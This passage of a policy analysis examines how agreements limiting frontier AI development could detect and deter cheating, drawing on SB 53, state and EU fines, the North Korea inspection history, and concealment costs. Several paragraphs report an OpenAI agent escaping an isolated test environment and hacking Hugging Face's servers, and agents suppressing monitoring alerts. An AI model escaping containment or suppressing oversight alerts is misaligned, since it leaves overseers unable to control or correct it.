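This leaves out honest mistakes. A developer may misjudge how much computing a run will need, or a subsidiary may not know that the rule covers it. Suppose inspectors find an unregistered run at 40% of cheats and 2% of honest developers. Finding one proves a breach, but raises suspicion of cheating only from 5% to 51%. The size of the run helps to distinguish cheating from a mistake. An honest developer could easily go slightly over the draft treaty's reporting threshold of 10²² operations, but a run of 10²⁵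 is a thousand times larger. If only one honest developer in 1,000 would mistakenly leave such a run unregistered, finding one raises suspicion to about 95%.

A cheating developer can also exploit the other half of Scher's dichotomy by registering a vague or misleading plan. If the authorities approve the plan, the violation looks like their error. Registration then shifts the dispute from what the developer did to how it described its plans. This is still progress, because inspectors can compare a written description with the code.

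Violations are harder to deal with when the parties dispute what a rule means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model in that category, apparently without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, according to Fortune (2026), but it also called the wording "ambiguous" and said that it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report. The two sides disagreed about what the rule required, even though they agreed on which model OpenAI had released. A developer that writes its own rules can leave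 them vague, so an agreement that relied on such frameworks would give cheats a ready excuse.

SB 53 also allows for honest error. Its ban on false statements, including those about catastrophic risk, exempts any that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). This exception lowers *p_h*, and honest companies could reasonably insist on it. But it brings back some of the ambiguity that a written rule was meant to remove, because the state may have to show that the company's mistake was unreasonable or dishonest.

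Clear rules also tend to be narrow. Under SB 53, developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the incident. Lawmakers had earlier narrowed several categories of incident to cases of actual harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

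The state pursued OpenAI anyway, using broader legal claims. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI had misled the public about safety and that its practices were a public nuisance. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). To win, the state will have to persuade a court about what counts as deceptive or dangerous, which is much harder than showing that a report never arrived.

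### Fines for companies

The penalties for breaking the clear rules are small. Under SB 53, a large developer can be liable for up to $1 million per violation if it makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or publish a required document, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

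New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect on 1 January 2027, allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also bans materially false statements, with a good-faith exception, and leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Illinois generally chose the stricter version where the other two laws differed (DLA Piper, 2026), but it still capped fines at $3 million.

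The European Union's AI Act is much tougher. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models that break the relevant rules or give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when asked. The fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine providers for negligence, so carelessness is a weaker excuse than under the American laws.

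SB 53 counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The table compares the maximum fines with that figure and with revenue of $50 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
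| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | at least 3% | 3% |

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could release a model a week earlier by skipping a test, and that this raised its revenue for the week by 1%, or nearly $10 million. A single fine of $1 million would not deter it even if discovery were certain. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, so the expected fine would exceed the gain if cheating raised the chance of a penalty by as little as 0.7 percentage points.

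The American fines could add up if a court treated each false log entry as a separate violation. A company that is caught may also lose customers, staff or investors. In the suit over the Hugging Face incident, Bonta seeks far more than SB 53's fines. He wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's business and take any profits from the practices he calls risky. So in California a clear breach carries a small penalty, and the large penalties depend on claims that are harder to prove.

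This may give companies a reason not to disclose incidents. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack, and the state's complaint also cites OpenAI's later report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Another company might decide that hiding a reportable incident, which carries a maximum fine of $1 million, is safer than publishing it. Hiding it would still be a considerable risk, because concealment could lead to a worse lawsuit later, and whistleblower protections make a leak more likely.

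Illinois's main addition affects *p_c*. From 1 January 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Latham & Watkins. Better detection adds little deterrence when the penalty is this small, but an auditor's report might trigger other consequences, such as the loss of a contract.

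Deterrence may not have been the main purpose of the American laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. On that view, modest fines are enough if most companies want to comply, but the deterrence argument concerns the companies that don't.

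### After detection, what?

No court can fine a state that breaks an AI agreement unless the state accepts the court's authority, so any penalty has to come from the other parties. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, studied this problem when the great powers were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection would not deter a country unless it feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains. In an article the following year, "After Detection—What?", he wrote that a country would still cheat if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

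Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would deter cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop the sanctions to protect policies it cared about more. Roberts explains that Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures, such as resuming nuclear tests, return the injured country to the position it would have held without the agreement. Punitive measures go further, using a military build-up to leave the violator worse off than before.

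Iklé doubted that restorative measures would deter much, since a cheat would gain if nobody responded and otherwise only return to where it started. He put the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". This is true of a country that gained nothing from the agreement, but one that values its rivals' restraint loses something when they abandon it. That loss is the only sanction in Gan's model, where a detection probability of 32% is enough to deter cheating. The detection probability would have to be about 88% if racing were worth 2.4 to each side instead of 1.0, since the agreement itself is worth only 2.5.

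Proposals for AI agreements include other responses. Scher and colleagues list export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would have the coalition disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary. Daley suggests that the parties make inspections more intrusive or suspend access to each other's markets.

| Response | What the cheat loses | Why the others may hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended benefits | Chips, markets or services that came with membership | Their own companies lose sales |
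| Sanctions | Trade, finance and travel | Sanctions are expensive and hard to keep up for years |
| Withdrawal | The others' restraint | The agreement ends for honest parties too |
| Sabotage | The forbidden model, or the chips that run it | The cheat may retaliate, and a mistake is an attack on an innocent country |

These responses require different amounts of evidence. By the earlier formula, if extra inspections harm an honest party a quarter as much as they help against a cheat, they make sense once suspicion passes 20%, and a single anomaly is enough to raise it that far. If mistaken sabotage does ten times as much harm as successful sabotage does good, suspicion has to exceed 91%. An agreement with only one severe penalty would therefore leave most anomalies unanswered, so Daley wants graduated consequences, with the parties agreeing beforehand on what counts as a significant breach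 and what the response will be. He also wants inspectors to be able to detect violations during training, because a later discovery provides "information, not a warning".

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic objected that the AI Futures Project's Plan A lacks such intermediate steps. Under the plan, the United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's AI computing, but the critic saw no procedure for settling disagreements short of that. Radar can show that a country has launched nuclear missiles, the critic added, but no comparably clear signal shows that AI development has become dangerous, and experts would argue about it. One of the plan's authors replied that leaving governments to bargain case by case would still improve on the present situation, and invited better proposals. Procedures could supply some of the missing signals, because it is much easier to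 agree that a training run is unregistered than that it is dangerous.

But a clear breach may look too trivial to punish. Roberts notes that during the Cold War it became important to distinguish Soviet violations that mattered militarily from those that only cast doubt on the Soviet leaders' honesty. Countries that a violation does not endanger also tend to stay out of the dispute, as Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely did over North Korea. If a state skips a safety test that may not work, other governments will be reluctant to start a trade war over it. The doubtful value of an unproven procedure therefore makes a severe penalty less likely, even when nobody disputes the breach. Negotiators could partly avoid this by attaching heavier penalties to breaches that suggest hidden development, such as an unregistered run or a refused inspection, and lighter ones to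 missed tests.

### North Korea, 1992 to 2009

In December 1985, North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency did not take effect until April 1992. On 4 May it submitted an initial report on its nuclear material. It told inspectors that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990.

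Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from the process, which should have shown signs of coming from the same fuel. By July they could see that the plutonium did not fit the fuel's declared history in the reactor, and that the waste was not consistent with both the plutonium and that history. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explained that this meant North Korea might have separated more plutonium than it had declared, and that the undeclared amount could be grams or kilograms.

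American satellites provided separate evidence. According to an account on a United Nations website, they showed two structures missing from the initial report, both of a type that usually holds nuclear waste, which North Korea had tried to disguise with trees and other camouflage. Waste from these sites could have helped show how much plutonium the country had really made. In September, officials from the agency briefly visited a one-storey building at one of the sites, which was under military control. They later learned it had another level underground.

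North Korea refused to let the inspectors return and take samples. It argued that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from another country. The agency replied that its own earlier samples had already cast doubt on the initial report, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. Without those earlier samples, North Korea could more easily have dismissed the pictures as an enemy's accusation, but two independent anomalies, one of them found by neutral inspectors, were much harder to explain away.

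On 9 February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection, which the agreement allowed when a state's information was inadequate. North Korea still refused access, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found it in non-compliance and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. North Korea had breached its obligation to give access, whatever the buildings contained, so the board did not have to prove that hidden plutonium existed. This strongly supports the claim that procedures can turn an ambiguous finding into a clear violation.

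The response was slow and mild. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal but allowed only limited inspections. A year later it hastily unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing the fuel's history. The agency's board then suspended all technical aid except medical aid, and North Korea left the agency three days later, on 13 June 1994, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

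Former US President Jimmy Carter visited North Korea that month, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and plutonium plant, and the United States would arrange for it to receive new nuclear power stations. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States, said sanctions were instrumental in bringing North Korea to a deal. But another government considering a violation could have noticed that discovery had led to an offer of power stations.

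The freeze held for eight years under continuous inspection, so detection did achieve something. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a separate uranium enrichment programme. Oil deliveries under the Agreed Framework stopped, and in December North Korea lifted the freeze, cut the agency's seals and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and in April the Security Council expressed concern.

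On 9 October 2006 North Korea reported its first nuclear test. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days later, more than 14 years after the samples failed to match. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another shutdown and left again in April 2009, when North Korea ended all cooperation. They had never been able to verify its initial 1992 report.

At each stage, the other countries had to decide again whether to respond, and North Korea could use the delay. An AI agreement could instead suspend a party's chip deliveries automatically if it refused an inspection, unless the other parties voted to continue them. The accused party's allies could no longer prevent the penalty by blocking a vote, because they would have to win one.

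## Whether a determined state can absorb the cost

A government that expects a response as slow and mild as the one North Korea met will not fear the penalty *F* much. The remaining deterrent is the concealment cost *H*, which the government bears whether or not anyone punishes it. Part of *H* is ordinary spending on forged records, duplicate tests and a team that keeps the declared project looking normal. The rest, which is harder to offset with money, is the loss of time, scarce researchers and computing power, and the risk that someone talks.

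### What a front costs

Suppose a state hides 500,000 H100-equivalents and employs 150 people at its declared project purely for show. At $40,000 each, the chips cost $20 billion. At $400,000 each per year, the staff cost $60 million a year. The chips last for several years, and over four years the staff would cost $240 million, or 1.2% as much as the chips.

These prices and staff numbers are assumptions, and 150 people may be too few to convince an inspector. The table also includes cases with the contributor counts for GPT-4 (287) and the first Gemini models (1,254), higher pay, cheaper chips and a smaller hidden project.

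| Front staff | Yearly cost of each | Hidden chips | Price of each | Four years of staff, as a share of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $400,000 | 500,000 | $40,000 | 1.2% |
| 287 | $1 million | 500,000 | $40,000 | 5.7% |
| 1,254 | $1 million | 500,000 | $40,000 | 25% |
| 1,254 | $1 million | 500,000 | $20,000 | 50% |
| 150 | $400,000 | 50,000 | $40,000 | 12% |

The front is therefore a minor expense for a large project, unless it needs more than a thousand well-paid people. It also needs its own chips, and 100,000 of them would add $4 billion. But a developer with paying customers already has a convincing declared project, so its front might cost almost nothing extra. Duplicate tests are cheaper still. The biology test described earlier takes about four chip-hours, so at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a cheat could run it a thousand times for $12,000.

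Verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A. A cheat might spend about as much on front staff, relative to the cost of its hardware, as an honest developer spends on monitoring equipment. A procedure that imposes only this kind of expense won't deter a cheat with a national budget.

Secrecy probably costs more than the front. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a guide for people who classify documents for the US Department of Energy, cites an estimate that information security can account for up to half the total cost of a classified development project. At that upper limit, a project that would cost $20 billion in the open would cost $40 billion in secret, and the extra $20 billion is more than 80 times what 150 front staff would cost over four years. The estimate is old, and Quist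 warns that nobody has measured these indirect costs well. It is also probably too high for AI, because much of the spending goes to chips, and guards and vetting do not double their price.

A major power could afford even the higher figure. Harrison (2009) calculated in *Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request* that the Pentagon's 2010 request included about $35.8 billion for classified acquisition programmes, or 17% of its acquisition funding. Spending $40 billion over four years would take 28% of that sum each year, before adjusting for inflation. Khan (2012) reported in *“Top Secret America” Price Tag at Record High* that the United States also spent at least $11.36 billion on guarding its secrets in 2011, not counting the CIA and several other agencies.

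### What secrecy does to research

Lost time is harder to estimate. Quist describes how classification slows research: teams repeat work others have already done, too few experts review the results, and good scientists are reluctant to take jobs in which they can't publish. Compartments, which restrict each person to the information their task requires, create the same problems within a project. A scientist may be unable to discuss a difficulty with a colleague who holds the same clearance.

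Isolation can leave a technical error uncorrected, as it did in German nuclear research during the Second World War. German scientists mismeasured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and so gave up on using it to slow neutrons in a reactor. American scientists had the right value but withheld it from publication, so nobody corrected the Germans. A hidden AI team could lose months in the same way, because it can't show its results to outside experts who might spot a mistake.

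Secret programmes also escape scrutiny from their funders. *Pentagon Budget Goes Black* (2005) attributes performance problems and rising costs in several classified American programmes partly to compartmentalisation and weak oversight. Its example is the A-12, a Navy attack aircraft that the Pentagon cancelled in 1991.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the obvious counterexample. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and its plant, payroll and workforce were comparable in size to the American car industry, yet most Americans learned of it only after the bombing of Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. It succeeded despite strict compartmentalisation. Quist attributes this to the project having recruited most of the leading nuclear scientists of the United States and its allies, so the people best able to use the information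 were already inside. A hidden AI project could not recruit on that scale without emptying the declared laboratories. Even in wartime, Soviet physicists noticed that well-known names had vanished from the journals and inferred that an American programme existed.

The physicist Leo Szilard, who worked on the first reactor, claimed after the war that the security policy had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. He was not a neutral witness, since he had openly opposed the army's compartmentalization of the work and the general in charge distrusted him, according to *Leo Szilard*, a biography from the US government's science information office, OSTI. But his figure gives a sense of scale. The project took 69 months from the first American government committee on uranium, in October 1939, to the first test in July 1945. If Szilard was right, it could have taken 51 months, and secrecy made it about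 35% longer.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set out five levels of protection for AI research methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. The top two would involve isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect this protection to conflict with productivity more sharply than protecting a trained model does, because ideas are in conversations and people's heads as well as in files. They do not estimate the loss, but they report that from 2012 to 2023 the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If compartments kept a hidden team eight months behind the best methods, its 500,000 chips would do the work of 250,000 with the best methods. That would waste $10 billion of hardware at the assumed price, far more than the front costs.

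A state may still get the secrecy it wants, though its progress may be slower as a result. During the Second World War, the US patent office imposed secrecy on more than 11,000 patent applications. Gross (2022) found that the affected firms moved their patenting into other fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960, and that fewer inventions built on the hidden ones. But the orders do seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

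### Would a government accept the price?

A government can hide a project in ways that no company can. Its police can watch the staff, its courts can jail anyone who talks, and its ministries can issue false official records. It can order people to join the project, and automation may reduce the number of people it has to trust. The gain could also be enormous. If leaders valued a decisive lead in AI at $1 trillion, an invented figure, spending $40 billion to get it would seem well worth it.

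The case against begins with speed, because what a state gains by cheating depends on how fast it can progress. In Gan's model of a pause, a country six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from what it learns from the leader. Once it catches up with the paused leader, it has nothing left to learn from it, and its own research runs at only 13% of the pace the leader could manage. In one simulation, the country cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and gets ahead, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the model's final milestone first, in month 39.6. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, and a cheat with more chips would do better. Still, a government that wants to win the whole race might conclude from such a model that cheating isn't worth it, while one that could exploit a year's military advantage might not.

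Governments are also divided. A trade ministry has a reason to oppose a secret project that could end access to foreign markets, and a general may prefer to spend the money on missiles. Officials who lose the argument still know about the project and may leak it or cut its funding. Leaders can avoid the argument by not telling likely objectors, and such internal secrecy may have protected MKULTRA, the CIA's mind-control experiments. This makes a project easier to start but leaves fewer critics to stop it going wrong.

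On balance, a major power could afford all the expense that procedures add to cheating, so that expense is a weak deterrent. Delay is a better one, although most of it comes from having to hide the project at all. Procedures add to the delay when they prevent the state from using its declared chips and staff.

### Three kinds of defector

For a cheat that keeps its declared project running as cover, the condition for complying was

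(*p_c* − *p_h*) × *F* + *H* > *G*.

The terms differ greatly between a company acting alone, a company protected by its government and a state programme. The figures below are invented and use the same scale as before, with the chance *p_h* of penalising an honest party held at 6% throughout.

| | Company acting alone | Company its government shields | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating, *G* | 0.35 | 0.35 | 5.00 |
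| Concealment cost, *H* | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Chance of a penalty, *p_c* | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Penalty, *F* | 1.46 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Left side of the condition | 0.94 | 0.27 | 1.72 |
| Better choice | Comply | Cheat | Cheat |

Procedures are probably best at deterring companies that act alone. Such a company has to hide from its own government as well as from foreign inspectors. Its executives risk prison, and it cannot threaten staff who want to talk. Scher describes established AI companies as generally law-abiding and guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, total effort on it would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. Scher calls the figure speculative, and it depends on credible enforcement.

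When a government shields the company, *G* stays the same but everything on the left side shrinks. Prosecutors ignore violations, officials warn the company of inspections, and police discourage leaks. The remaining penalty comes from abroad and may fall on one firm. The other parties could respond by treating a shielded company's breach as the government's own. If that restored *F* to 1.46, the left side would be 0.50 and complying would again be the better choice. The government would then have a reason to police the company itself.

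For a state programme, *H* is larger than for a company, despite the help of the police, because the project is bigger and its delays matter more. *F* is also larger, since sanctions would hit a whole economy. But each is still far smaller than the gain of 5. If discovery comes early enough to take the gain away, complying is the better choice once *p_c* exceeds about 52%, by the formula given earlier for that case. If secrecy also slows the project so much that the gain falls to 3, the threshold drops to about 36%. Deterring a state therefore depends mainly on delay and timely discovery, and Scher and Thiergart regard well-resourced states as the main threat to an agreement.

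### Checks that expose too much

Raising the chance of catching a state that cheats requires that state to let foreigners see more, which it may refuse to do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this is the main reason rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the rivals won't reach an agreement.

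In one of their cases, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty, and the inspections never reassured anyone. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on German arms without inspections. The naval powers did agree to limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections.

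Their model gives a condition for deterring a cheat. Let λ be the chance that a period of secret development succeeds, τ the chance that the other side detects it in that period, *S* the value that the agreement creates and the cheat would forfeit, *D* the benefit of success compared with being punished, and *k* the cost of a period's work. Leaving out discounting, the agreement can hold if

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ × *D* − *k*.

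The cheat forfeits *S* if the other side detects it, and also if it succeeds first, because success is visible to everyone. Suppose λ is 10%, *S* is 4, *D* is 20 and *k* is 0.2. Then τ has to be at least 39% to deter cheating. If procedures force the cheat to spend more on concealment, so that *k* rises to 0.6, the required τ falls to 28%. If the state would accept monitoring that gives at most a 30% chance of detection, the procedures make an agreement possible.

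So concealment costs can ease the problem by letting inspectors deter cheating while seeing less, but only if the procedures themselves reveal little. If a rival can also learn from the staff log which scientists work on military projects, the state might tolerate only a 25% chance of detection, which would again rule out the agreement. Reports of training code carry the same risk.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what other secrets are kept near what inspectors want to see. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be mild where civilian companies run the sites and a free press already reports on the country, and severe where the military runs them and the government hides much else. Many AI data centres are commercial, which eases the trade-off, but the same building may also serve an intelligence agency, and its owner may fear industrial spies more than military ones. AI also has valuable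 civilian uses, which states don't want to limit. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, treat this as a general dilemma for agreements on technology.

Some checks reveal very little. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that would report only their approximate location. They also suggest limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, so that a group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links but only slow external ones. The slow links would carry a model's answers to users but not the much larger flow of data that training across many groups requires. Inspectors could confirm the limit without reading any code. The limit would not stop a small training run within one group.

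The alternative is to open research to everyone. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that outside auditors can achieve a great deal, but that anything short of full transparency would make it harder to know whether to trust very powerful AI systems. It was written by someone who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and is developing a more limited system based on auditors. Auditors can keep a developer's secrets from its rivals, so they ease the trade-off if both governments trust them.

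Coe and Vaynman's model has no false alarms, and its monitoring costs no money. In Gan's model, monitoring costs money but reveals nothing useful to a rival. A negotiator has to pay for monitoring and also risk revealing useful information, so the range of acceptable agreements is probably narrower than either model implies. That range can also change over time. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can enable agreements between adversaries.

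### If the state cheats anyway

Procedures may still slow a state that they fail to deter, and give others earlier warning. In Gan's model, a warning is useful if the other side can detect the secret programme and respond before the cheating state catches up. A state that starts cheating a year into the pause needs 8.6 months to catch up. If its rival takes two months to restart its own programme, inspectors have to find the secret one within 6.6 months. If concealment made the secret programme 35% slower, as Szilard thought it had made the Manhattan Project, inspectors would have 9.6 months.

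Slowing down cheating is especially valuable because countries will pay for only so much monitoring. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 1.5 to each country. At the assumed prices, that sum would buy enough monitoring for a 49% chance of detecting cheating within the first 12-month window. A 90% chance would require more than three times as much monitoring, and the agreement would then cost the countries more than it was worth. If cheating took 35% longer, the original amount of monitoring would have a 59% chance of detecting it in time.

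Other countries can use the delay for safety research, though how much this helps is uncertain. In Gan's simulations, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 7% if both keep a 24-month pause and continue safety research. The 7% figure is based on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger for everyone. If the other country also completes its programme, the chance is 79%, almost the same as if both had raced. The pause would also help less if one side broke it.

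The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about delay. It calculates that a state that hid 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). *Additional research for Plan A* calls the group's modelling of covert projects its current best guess and lists covert projects among the subjects that need more work. A decade would allow time for better detection tools, new defectors and re-examining old records, but also for better training methods, which would help the hidden project.

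Other governments must also be willing to act on a warning, as they were slow to do with North Korea.
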